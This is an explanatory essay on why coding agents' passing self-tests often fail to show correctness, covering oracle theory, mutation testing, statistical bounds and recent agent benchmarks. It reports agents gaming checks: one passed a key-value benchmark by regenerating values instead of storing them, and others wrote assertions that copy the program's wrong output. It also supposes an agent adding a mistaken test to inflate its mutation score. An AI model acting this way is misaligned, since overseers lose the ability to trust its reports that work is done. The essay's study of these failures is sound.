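# Teaching AI agents to recognize when their own tests cannot settle the question

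## What a passing test can and cannot show

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change them and run commands, and that keeps working until it judges a task finished. These agents now write a good deal of software, and write and run many of the tests that check it. When the tests pass, the agent usually reports success. Whether to believe that report depends on whether the tests would have failed if the program were wrong. Work on this question draws on fifty years of software-testing theory, on statistics, on the psychology of self-assessment and, more recently, on experiments with the agents themselves. The practical aim is an agent that recognizes when its own checks do not settle whether the program is correct, and then reports the result as unverified, asks a person or stops.

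Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a coding agent, lists three phases in the agent's work: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide to the same product, gives the example of a request for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works". It stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Its final report therefore rests on a judgement, and the test run is often the main evidence for it.

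*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that tests people wrote before the agent started work are valuable because they reflect the developers' intent. But these tests often miss the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of changes that agents proposed to shared code bases, existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents had changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python proposals, they ran none of the changed lines. Much of the new code is therefore left for self-tests, the ones an agent writes to check its own code.

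### One function and three tests

Take an online shop with the following rule: orders of $50 or more ship free, and smaller orders pay $5. That sentence is the specification, the statement of what the program must do. An agent writes this function:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

It then writes three tests, which expect a charge of $5 on a $20 order and $0 on orders of $80 and $120. The expected value in each test is the test oracle, which is whatever is used to judge whether an output is correct.

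The function passes all three tests, but it wrongly charges $5 to a customer who spends exactly $50, because the agent wrote ">" where the rule needs ">=". The corrected function would pass the same three tests. This is a case of underdetermined verification, meaning that every check the agent ran is compatible with both a right result and a wrong one.

Test adequacy is the degree to which a set of tests would expose the faults that matter if they were present. It depends on the tests and the possible faults, so writing a correct program by luck does not improve it. If the agent had happened to type ">=", its report of success would have been true, but it would have had no better evidence for it.

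### Adequate tests and available oracles

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) seemed to contradict this in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, where they proved that, under the right conditions, a successful test does show that there are no errors.

The conditions concern the criterion a tester uses to pick tests, such as "run every branch of the program at least once". A criterion is reliable, in their sense, if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of those sets fails. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single passing test set that satisfies it is enough to show that the program has no errors. If there were an error, at least one such set would fail, by validity, and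 so all of them would, by reliability, including the one that passed.

Such a criterion is hard to find. In the shipping function, orders of $20 and $80 exercise both branches and pass. Orders of $50 and $80 also exercise both branches, but the $50 test fails. Covering every branch is therefore valid here but not reliable. The criterion "test only orders above $60" is reliable because every test set that satisfies it passes, but no such test set can reveal the bug. Goodenough and Gerhart used their own examples to show that running all statements, predicates or paths does not usually make a test reliable.

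*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reviews attempts to define when a program has been tested enough. Ideally, all test sets that meet a criterion would agree on whether the program passes, and at least one would reveal an error if the program contained any. William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand added in 1980 that, for any given program, a criterion satisfies at least one of them, because if no test set that meets it can reveal an error, all of them agree. Researchers turned to usable approximations. Some are stopping rules, which class a test set as sufficient or not. Others are measurements between 0 and 1, such as the share of statements that the tests run, or the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch. Both kinds assess a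 test set against a program and a specification without using the test results, so "stop when all tests pass", the natural rule for a coding agent, is not an adequacy criterion. Zhu and colleagues also concede that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of software that passes "remains unclear".

All of this assumes that somebody can recognize a correct output. Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* challenged that assumption. It calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists or if applying one would be too difficult in practice. The clearest example is a program that people write to find an answer they don't have. Testers can still partially check such a program by comparing its output with that of a second, independently written program or by trying simple inputs with known answers.

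*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the standard survey of the subject, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by Howden. It defines an oracle as a partial function from a record of what the tester did and observed to true or false, so for some runs the oracle gives no verdict. The survey contrasts this with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody knows except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is really acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything acceptable, but in general no oracle is both.

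Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317 it comes from a formal specification, and in 245 it is derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on obvious failures such as crashes. Only the remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle is available. In those cases the final source is a person, who may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

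### Three reasons a pass can leave the question open

Passing tests may not show that a program is correct because the tests are too weak, the oracle is wrong, or nothing the agent can run would settle the question. All three cases look the same to the agent, since every test passes, but they require different remedies.

The problem in the shipping example as it stands is weak tests, which also turn up in the benchmarks researchers use to grade coding agents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from which reviewers had already removed vague descriptions and tests that rejected valid fixes. Of the solutions the benchmark counted as correct, 7.8% failed the developers' own tests. The remedy for weak tests is more tests, and the agent can add the one missing for the shipping function, an order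 of exactly $50.

But suppose the agent does add the $50 test, runs the function, and copies the 5 it returns into the test as the expected value. The input is well chosen, but the expected value is wrong. The suite is now worse than before, because the faulty function passes it and the corrected one would fail. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which language models often did this, writing assertions (the lines that compare an output with an expectation) that recorded the program's actual behaviour instead of the intended one.

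Their own study concerns a cruder defect, the missing or nearly empty oracle. They classified 86,156 changes that agents made to test files by the kind of assertion added, and 80.2% added none or only a weak one, such as a check that some result exists. A test with no assertions passes unless the code crashes, so in Barr and colleagues' terms it is complete but far from sound. The 80.2% may overstate the problem, because the classifier covered only added lines and could count a file as weak even if it already held good assertions. Newly created files are a fairer sample, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025, several generations ago. But the classifier also counted any comparison with a specific value as strong, even if the value was wrong, as in the mistaken $50 test.

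Adding more tests of the same sort does not fix a wrong oracle. The agent needs an expected value that does not come from the program. In the shop's case, it can get that value from the rule, which specifies what happens at $50.

Suppose the shop now issues $10 coupons, and a customer puts $55 of goods in the basket and pays $45. The rule does not cover whether this order ships free. The agent can run the function on 55 and on 45, but any expected value it writes into a test will be its own guess. Somebody at the shop has to decide. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes a workflow that includes this step, in which agents wrote new versions of ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. While planning each program, the agent recorded every gap or ambiguity in the manual and passed it to a human operator with a suggested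 resolution. The operator's decision then became part of the plan.

Krentsel and colleagues describe what can happen when nobody notices a missing requirement. An agent was assigned to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. It achieved a sixfold gain in throughput and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not include keeping whatever clients put in the store. Krentsel and colleagues had not thought to write that down, and they remark that few people would.

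Their analysis sorts failures a little differently, into three gaps. An evaluation gap exists when the evaluator accepts a program that violates the stated requirements under the conditions the developers modelled. Weak tests and wrong oracles are both examples, and a sound formal proof can close this gap. A requirement gap lies between the stated requirements and what people want, and a model gap lies between the assumed environment and the real one. A proof closes neither, because it starts from the same requirements and assumptions. The key-value store had both a requirement gap and a model gap. A benchmark with unpredictable values would have exposed the trick, so testing could have helped, but someone first had to realize that the store was meant to keep the values.

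Krentsel and colleagues grant that extra reviewers catch ordinary defects. But if those reviewers work from the same requirements and the same benchmark, they examine the program more closely without gaining new evidence about what its users want or what conditions it will face in use.

Some small systems are exceptions. If an 8-bit adder only has to return the sum of two numbers modulo 256, the specification is complete, and a tester can run all 65,536 pairs of inputs. A pass then settles the question, unless someone also cares about the circuit's timing or power consumption.

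### Confidence in the answer and adequacy of the check

An agent can be confident that its program is right and still have a check that is worth very little. Bayes' rule shows how the two come apart. Suppose that, before any testing, the program has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and that a correct program passes the suite with probability 0.98 (the missing 2% allows for the odd faulty test). Let q be the share of wrong programs that also pass. Then

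P(correct | pass) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × q)

If q is 0.60, the probability that the work is correct after a pass is 0.49/0.79, or 0.62. If q is 0.05, it is 0.49/0.515, or 0.95. The agent sees the same passing suite in both cases. With the weak suite, a pass raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.62, which is little basis for telling someone the work is done.

A failure would have lowered the probability of correctness to about 0.05 with the weak suite and 0.02 with the strong one. This is Dijkstra's remark in numerical form, since even a weak suite can provide good evidence of a fault, but only a strong one provides good evidence that there is none.

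A second agent with an easier task might start at 0.92, run the weak suite, and also end at 0.95. Both agents could truthfully report 95% confidence, and over many tasks both could be right 95% of the time. But the first got its confidence from the test run, while the second had nearly all of it beforehand. If the second agent's initial confidence was misplaced, the weak suite would probably not have corrected it. Experiments that record only a model's confidence that it is right cannot distinguish the two agents.

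They differ in q, which the test output does not contain. To estimate q, the agent must consider which wrong programs it might plausibly have written and whether these tests would have caught them. Rerunning the suite does not help, because the wrong programs that passed once will pass again. For the coupon question, even a good estimate of q is useless, because the word "correct" in the formula has no settled meaning until the shop decides.

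### The rule of three

Often nobody needs a flawless program, only one that rarely fails, and here statistics can turn a run of passing tests into a definite bound. Suppose the program fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p. The chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

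(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/N. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples above 30. The approximation is rough for smaller samples. For three tests it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

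The three shipping tests do not support even that conclusion, because the agent picked them by hand. The rule assumes that the tester draws inputs independently and at random, in the proportions in which they will occur in real use. Three hundred near-copies of one input provide little more evidence than one. The rule also assumes that an oracle catches every failure and that p stays constant, so the program must not change during the count. An agent that edits its code after each failure and reruns the same tests until they pass has fitted the program to those tests rather than collected a random sample. To use the rule, it would have to draw fresh inputs for the final version.

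Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound shrinks slowly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), applied this to systems such as flight control, where the required probability of failure is on the order of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for missions of one to ten hours. A system that fails with probability 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission runs for about 10^10 hours, on average, before failing. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

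Butler and Finelli also examined whether a record of bugs found and fixed could replace such long testing, using statistical models that extrapolate a program's reliability from its history of repairs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet the 10^-9 target, and that finding the last one alone would take some 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But somebody must also decide whether each output is right, which often takes far longer than producing it. If ordinary software runs quickly and has a trustworthy oracle, an agent can easily run 3,000 random tests. If they all pass, it can reasonably report that the software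 "fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, with 95% confidence."

### Monitoring and control

To choose between such a report, another test and a question to the user, an agent has to assess its own work and act on the assessment. Psychologists call this metacognition, and they usually describe it with the framework from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. The framework separates an object level, where thinking or remembering happens, from a meta-level that holds a model of it. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, and control passes information back to start, continue or end an activity. For a coding agent, monitoring would include estimating whether its tests could have exposed a likely fault, and control would include writing a sharper test, asking the user or stopping. Control yields no information by itself, so it depends on monitoring, which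 can be very inaccurate. In one of Nelson's experiments, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it with 100% accuracy. They stopped when they felt ready, but recalled 49% on the test.

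## Mutation testing: planting faults to measure a test suite

An agent can estimate how many wrong programs would pass its tests by making some and running the tests on them. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described this method, now known as mutation testing, in *Hints on Test Data Selection* in 1978. A tool copies the program, plants one small fault in the copy, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests. The faulty copy is called a mutant, and it is said to be killed if any test fails and to survive if they all pass.

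DeMillo and his colleagues had two reasons for planting such small faults. They thought that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so most real faults are small deviations. They also thought that tests sensitive enough to catch every simple fault will catch most complicated ones, which they called the coupling effect. Neither claim is a theorem. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) mentions the argument that higher-order mutants, which combine several faults, imitate real faults better. But the number of combinations grows so quickly that running them all is impractical.

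### Five mutants of the shipping function

The tester first runs the tests on the unmodified program, and all of them must pass. The shipping function passes its three tests despite its mistake at exactly $50. Next, the tool applies mutation operators, which are rules for making small changes, such as replacing one comparison with another. It then runs every test on every mutant. Here are the charges that the original and five mutants return:

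| Version | Change | $20 order | $80 order | $120 order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 5 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| Mutant 1 | `>` becomes `<` | 0 | 5 | 5 | killed |
| Mutant 2 | `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 5 | 1 | 1 | killed |
| Mutant 3 | `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 6 | 0 | 0 | killed |
| Mutant 4 | `>` becomes `>=` | 5 | 0 | 0 | survives |
| Mutant 5 | `return 0` becomes `return -0` | 5 | 0 | 0 | equivalent |

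Finally, the tester examines the mutants that no test killed. Mutant 5 is an equivalent mutant. Minus zero is zero, so it behaves exactly like the original and no test could kill it. Mutant 4 behaves differently from the original, but only for an order of exactly $50.

The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out the equivalent ones:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 3 / (5 − 1) = 75%

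Some researchers keep equivalent mutants in the count. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), for example, removes only duplicates, on the grounds that equivalents are usually rare. If equivalents are counted, the three shipping tests score 60%, and even a perfect suite could score at most 80%.

If the mutants resemble mistakes an agent might have made, the share that survives is an estimate of q, the share of wrong programs that pass. Here that would be 25%, though four mutants are far too few for a serious estimate. The survivor is more useful than the score. Mutant 4 passes every test the agent has but gives a different result from the original program on one input, so the tests don't settle whether a $50 order ships free. The agent can check the shop's rule and find that the mutant is the correct program.

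An agent optimizing only for its score could instead add the mistaken test from the earlier example, which expects a $5 charge on a $50 order. That test kills mutant 4 and raises the score to 100%.

Suppose the agent corrects the function and adds a test that expects free shipping at $50. A new round of mutants might include one that lowers the threshold from 50 to 49. This mutant passes all four tests, and the agent needs a test with a $49.99 order to kill it. The tests at $49.99 and $50 then determine the threshold to within a cent.

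### Recognizing equivalent mutants

Mutant 5 is easy to recognize as equivalent, but no method can do this for every mutant. Suppose a function runs a program P, which needs no input, and then returns 1, while its mutant runs P and returns 2. If P stops, the two functions return different numbers, but if P runs forever, neither returns and the mutant is equivalent. A method that always recognized equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any such program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

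Tools can detect some equivalent mutants. For example, if a mutant compiles to the same machine code as the original, the two must be equivalent. But the equivalent mutants that remain can distort the score. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which between 4% and 39% of mutants were equivalent. At 39%, a perfect suite would score only 61% if nobody removed the equivalent mutants, and an agent that saw only that score could not tell whether more tests would help.

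Shu and colleagues tested how well language models can tell whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program, using 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. When simply asked whether two pieces of code meant the same, GPT-4 scored 54% on Java and 19% on C. Much smaller models trained for the task did far better, with the best reaching 87% on Java and 92% on C. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so its low scores are weak evidence about current agents.

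Meta has used a language model to judge equivalence in ACH, a tool that writes tests for particular kinds of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its use against privacy faults in 10,795 Android classes. A single model, Llama 3.1 70B, creates a mutant by planting a fault similar to a past privacy bug, judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original code, and writes a test that should fail on the mutant and pass on the original.

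To check the judge, the researchers examined 381 mutants by hand and found 137 of them equivalent. If "unsure" answers count as "equivalent", 79% of the mutants the judge set aside were equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Many of those it missed differed from the original only in a comment describing a bug that the fault-planting model had not introduced. Once the researchers stripped added comments and discarded identical copies automatically, the two figures rose to 95% and 96%.

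Foster and colleagues do not take this as proof that the model is good at judging program equivalence, because for most of the mutants it was obvious whether the behaviour had changed. The human assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. Overlooking an equivalent mutant also does little harm in ACH. Engineers see only the tests that have killed a mutant, and a killed mutant cannot be equivalent, so the mistake only wastes computing time. A mistake is more serious when an agent reports on its own tests, because if it dismisses a real gap as an equivalent mutant, it leaves that gap out of its report.

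### Coverage, mutants and real faults

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because the tests must be run again for each mutant. Developers more often measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests run. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied how well coverage predicts a suite's ability to catch faults in large Java projects, using mutants as stand-ins for faults. Larger suites killed more mutants. Among suites of the same size, coverage correlated only moderately with the share of all mutants killed, and only weakly with the share killed among the mutants that the tests reached.

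Their result matters only if mutants are a fair substitute for real faults. René Just and colleagues tested this the same year on bugs that developers had found and fixed. Suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more of the real bugs, and coverage alone did not explain the relationship. Mike Papadakis and colleagues later found that the relationship largely disappeared when they held suite size constant.

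*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) returned to the question with tests written by language models. Eleven models, two of them run in two modes, wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a real bug. The models wrote one suite from the corrected version of each method and another from the buggy version. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the buggy one.

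For suites written from corrected code, the average mutation score and the number of bugs detected had a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 model settings, and branch coverage did equally well. With the number of tests held fixed, the correlation for mutation scores was between 0.70 and 0.83. But among suites written by a single model, both measures correlated only weakly with bug detection. A mutation score can therefore help someone choose between models, but it is a poor guide to which of one agent's suites would have caught a bug, and an agent assessing its own work has to judge individual suites.

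When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was uninformative in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for this buggy code. Mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the program as it stands, which excludes every test that exposes an existing bug. The shipping function already had such a bug. Its mutation score of 75% did not indicate that the function was wrong, and the surviving mutant helped only because the agent could look up the right answer outside the code.

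*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) examines individual decisions in a program rather than overall scores. Each decision has two outcomes, such as an "if" condition being true or false. For each outcome that the tests exercise, the researchers' tool, Veritas, forces the program to take the opposite one and records whether a test fails. They applied it to eleven Java libraries with 51,382 outcomes, of which the developers' tests exercised 32,944. For 79.8% of the exercised outcomes, the forced change made a test fail. For 18.2%, the program took a different path but every affected test still passed. The remaining 2% gave no clear result. Even among methods with every outcome covered, a third had at least one outcome that could change without a test failing.

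Some of these gaps come from weak assertions. One method turns a command-line option into text, and the tests exercise all eight of its outcomes. Seven of those outcomes can change without failing a test, because the tests check only that the text exists and begins with a certain prefix. Other gaps come from missing inputs. One function checks whether two intervals are adjacent, and its test uses one pair that touches and one that overlaps. Adding a pair that is separated covers no new outcome, but it catches two changes that the original test misses.

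Of 12,822 mutants that an ordinary tool would report as survivors in these libraries, 53% never altered the program's path, so no stronger assertion on the same inputs could have caught them. Mutant 4 of the shipping function is an example. The other 47% altered the path without making any test fail, though such a change may be harmless. When Rahman and colleagues examined 22 unnoticed changes closely, they found that 11 needed a different input to be caught and two needed a stronger check, while eight made no difference to any relevant result and one was an artefact of the measurement. Still, these gaps generally indicate weak testing. Code controlled by outcomes that could change unnoticed was 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to contain an undetected fault of another kind than code controlled by checked outcomes.

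### How agents do on whole applications

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to write a complete test suite for an entire application, rather than a single method, from its written specification and without seeing any implementation. The benchmark contains 165 open-source command-line programs in Rust, Go, C and C++, each with a working implementation, a reference test suite and an average of 74 mutants.

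A random edit to the code might break no stated requirement, or dozens of them, so the researchers worked from the specification. They picked six reference tests for each section. For each test, a coding agent created a mutant by altering the working program to violate the requirement behind that test. The researchers kept the three best mutants per section and had an agent revise them so that as few other tests as possible would fail. They then dropped any mutant that its intended test did not kill, or that more than 20% of the unrelated tests killed. The share of mutants killed only by their intended test rose from 32% before the revision to 73% after it.

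This method can produce very narrow faults. Without further instructions, an agent made a mutant that failed only if the user entered the exact three domain names in the reference test. The researchers therefore told the agents to change the underlying logic. The new mutant kept only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

A generated test is valid if it passes on the working implementation, and only valid tests count towards the mutation score. Egashira and colleagues also had the same agents write programs from the specifications, and ran the reference tests on those programs.

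| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

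On average 88% of the tests were valid, so the agents usually knew what the programs should do. They were much worse at choosing tests that would expose a faulty program. Sol's low mutation score evidently didn't come from doubt about the right answers. When the researchers also gave it the working program, so that it could look up the correct output for any input, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

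Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, although Opus wrote only 9% fewer. The suites also lacked combinations of inputs. One program searches any number of code files for a pattern, and its mutant ignored the second file. Opus killed the mutant by testing the command with two files, while Sol used only one. Some assertions were also too loose. A mutant that produced a completion script for the wrong shell survived because Opus checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands.

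Using more computation raised Sol's score from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at a very high one. Combining test suites from different models helped less. Opus's suites alone killed 54% of the mutants, and adding Sol's and Gemini's raised that to 59%, leaving 41% undetected.

If these mutants were typical of agents' mistakes, q would be about 0.45 for the best agent. A pass would then raise the probability that a program is correct from 0.50 to only 0.69, under the assumptions of the earlier Bayes example. Real mistakes are probably easier to catch, because the researchers selected faults that almost no test detects. But the benchmark is easier than ordinary work in another way, because its specifications are far more detailed than ordinary documentation. Sol's score on 30 of the programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documents.

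A few agents tested their own tests unprompted, by writing a trial program and planting faults in it. Opus did this in 33 of the 165 tasks, Gemini in 12, DeepSeek in four and Sol in none. This is the clearest sign in the benchmark of agents checking whether their tests could fail. The practice may have contributed to Opus's lead, although Sol outscored DeepSeek without it.

### Attempts to get stronger tests

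The simplest remedy is to show the model the surviving mutants. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) lists them in the prompt and asks for tests aimed at each one. For a function that checks dates, a single request to Llama 3.3 produced 13 tests that killed 70% of 30 mutants. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) works in rounds, describing each survivor in words to a test-writing agent and returning later to any that remain. A model can also try to write mutants that survive. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 1.2 attempts per problem when it could see the tests its mutants had to pass, and about twice as many when it could not.

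Meta's experience suggests that targeting mutants produces tests that targeting coverage would miss. Of the 571 tests ACH generated, 277 added no line coverage, so a coverage filter would have discarded them. An earlier Meta tool that tried only to increase coverage killed 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH. Engineers accepted 73% of the ACH tests they reviewed at testing events. But ACH's prompt states that the original code is correct. This is reasonable at Meta, where the tests protect working software against later changes. An agent that has just written the code cannot assume this, and if it does, it might well write the test that expects $5 on a $50 order.

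Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, used mutants to train a model. They started from CodeRM-8B, a model built to write many tests for each function, and noticed that the first five of its 20 tests typically accounted for over 85% of the suite's mutation score. Most of the later ones repeated earlier checks. They therefore trained it by reinforcement learning to write tests one at a time, with a reward for each test that depends on what the earlier ones have already killed:

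gain = sum of the weights of mutants that this test kills and no earlier test killed

reward = −(penalty), if the gain is zero

reward = a × (quality of the assertions) + b × gain, if the gain is positive

The weights favour mutants in complex code; a and b are constants. The penalty for a redundant test grows exponentially as the suite gets longer. A test that does not run gets a larger fixed penalty and ends the attempt.

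On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, training raised the mutation score from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average suite shrank from 7.6 tests to 6.1. When the researchers also rewarded repeated kills, the score was only 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundancy, the score stayed high, but the suites grew to an average of 14.2 tests. One function checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and its mutant skipped rotation by one place. CodeRM-8B tested lists that needed no rotation or a rotation by two places, and missed the fault. The trained model tested [2, 1], which needs a rotation by one place, and caught it.

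A gain of 28.5 points in mutation score brought a gain of only about three points in picking correct programs. When the researchers used the tests to choose among ten candidate solutions to each problem, the choice was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B and 70.1% for a perfect selector. One likely reason for the small gain is that only 75% of the trained model's tests agreed with the correct solution. The training rewards strong tests but doesn't require the model to estimate how strong they are, so it doesn't teach the model when to call a result unverified.

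Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can tell an agent to use mutation testing. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), Dan Luu tried this instruction along with 25 other prompts and four longer sets of written guidance. The task, taken from Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages, was to implement the Zstd compression format from its specification, without access to the internet or the grading tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the implementations in Rust, with 80 runs for each prompt at each of two effort levels.

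The agents told to use mutation testing mostly wrote ordinary tests and sometimes changed a few things in the code. Luu found only a few cases of real mutation testing. These agents solved the task less often than agents given no testing instructions, although Luu cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the results. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about mutation testing itself. Naming the technique was not enough to make this model carry it out, and the same was true of most other techniques on the list.

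A short set of instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest. Before writing any code, the agent had to list likely mistakes and alternative readings of the specification, then find a check that would distinguish between them. This is close to mutation testing, except that the faults are imagined in advance and can come from the specification as well as the code. The agents were good at naming the risky parts of the task but often failed to design tests that could expose errors in them. For example, Zstd reverses the order of certain bits between encoding and decoding. In one run, the agent identified this as a danger, worked out the answer separately, audited its code and still got the order wrong. Its test input was a palindrome, so the test could not detect whether the order was reversed.

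### Faults with no code to mutate

Suppose the shop's rule also charges $20 for orders sent abroad, but the agent overlooked that part. The shipping function contains no code about destinations, so mutation operators have nothing to change. With tests on both sides of the $50 boundary, the agent could kill every non-equivalent mutant and score 100%, even though the program undercharges every customer abroad.

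Mutants can detect an omission like this only if they come from something other than the code. TestSuiteBench derives them from requirements, so an agent that overlooks a requirement may lose marks for it. But those mutants were built and checked with a finished program and a reference test suite, and an agent writing new software has neither. ACH starts from a description of an earlier bug, which helps only with kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a language model to translate code into a description of its purpose and then back into code, and treats the mistranslations as mutants. These differ in form from the usual small edits, but the description still comes from the program, so it is unlikely to include a requirement that the programmer forgot.

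## Tests that share their author's mistakes

An agent that overlooks the $20 charge for orders abroad will probably write no test for it either, because it bases both the program and the tests on the same reading of the rule. If it takes "$50 or more" to mean "more than $50", it may write a faulty function and a test that the function passes. Asking the same agent for more tests may only produce more tests with the same mistake.

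### Verifiers that reject correct work

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' checks separately from their code by asking agents to write only a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution to a task. Writing a verifier is in one respect harder than solving the task, because a solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject everything else. Its author therefore has to know which features of a solution the task requires and which are left to the solver.

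The benchmark contains 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95, a solution is a set of calls to software tools with the right arguments. In 80, it is a series of actions that should leave a simulated environment, such as a bank's records, in the right state. In the other 47, it is a change to a code base. The agent gets the same instructions and environment as a solver, and it can test a draft of the verifier on solutions it writes itself. The researchers then run the finished verifier on 4,993 hidden cases. Of these, 1,566 are valid, including a reference solution for each task and variants that do the same job in another form or by another route. The 3,427 invalid cases include ordinary errors and 798 attacks, such as solutions that fake a success message.

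Professional verifiers have flaws too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the source benchmarks had defects. In 35 of those, the original verifier counted skipped tests as passes. To check the hidden cases for the remaining tasks, they planted 1,410 faults in the reference verifiers, and the cases exposed all of them.

The score combines the true positive rate, which is the percentage of valid solutions that a verifier accepts, with the true negative rate, the percentage of invalid ones that it rejects:

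score = true positive rate + true negative rate − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100. One that rejects everything gets 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that accepts everything. Here are seven of the 19 models, all using the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its working loop):

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
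| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

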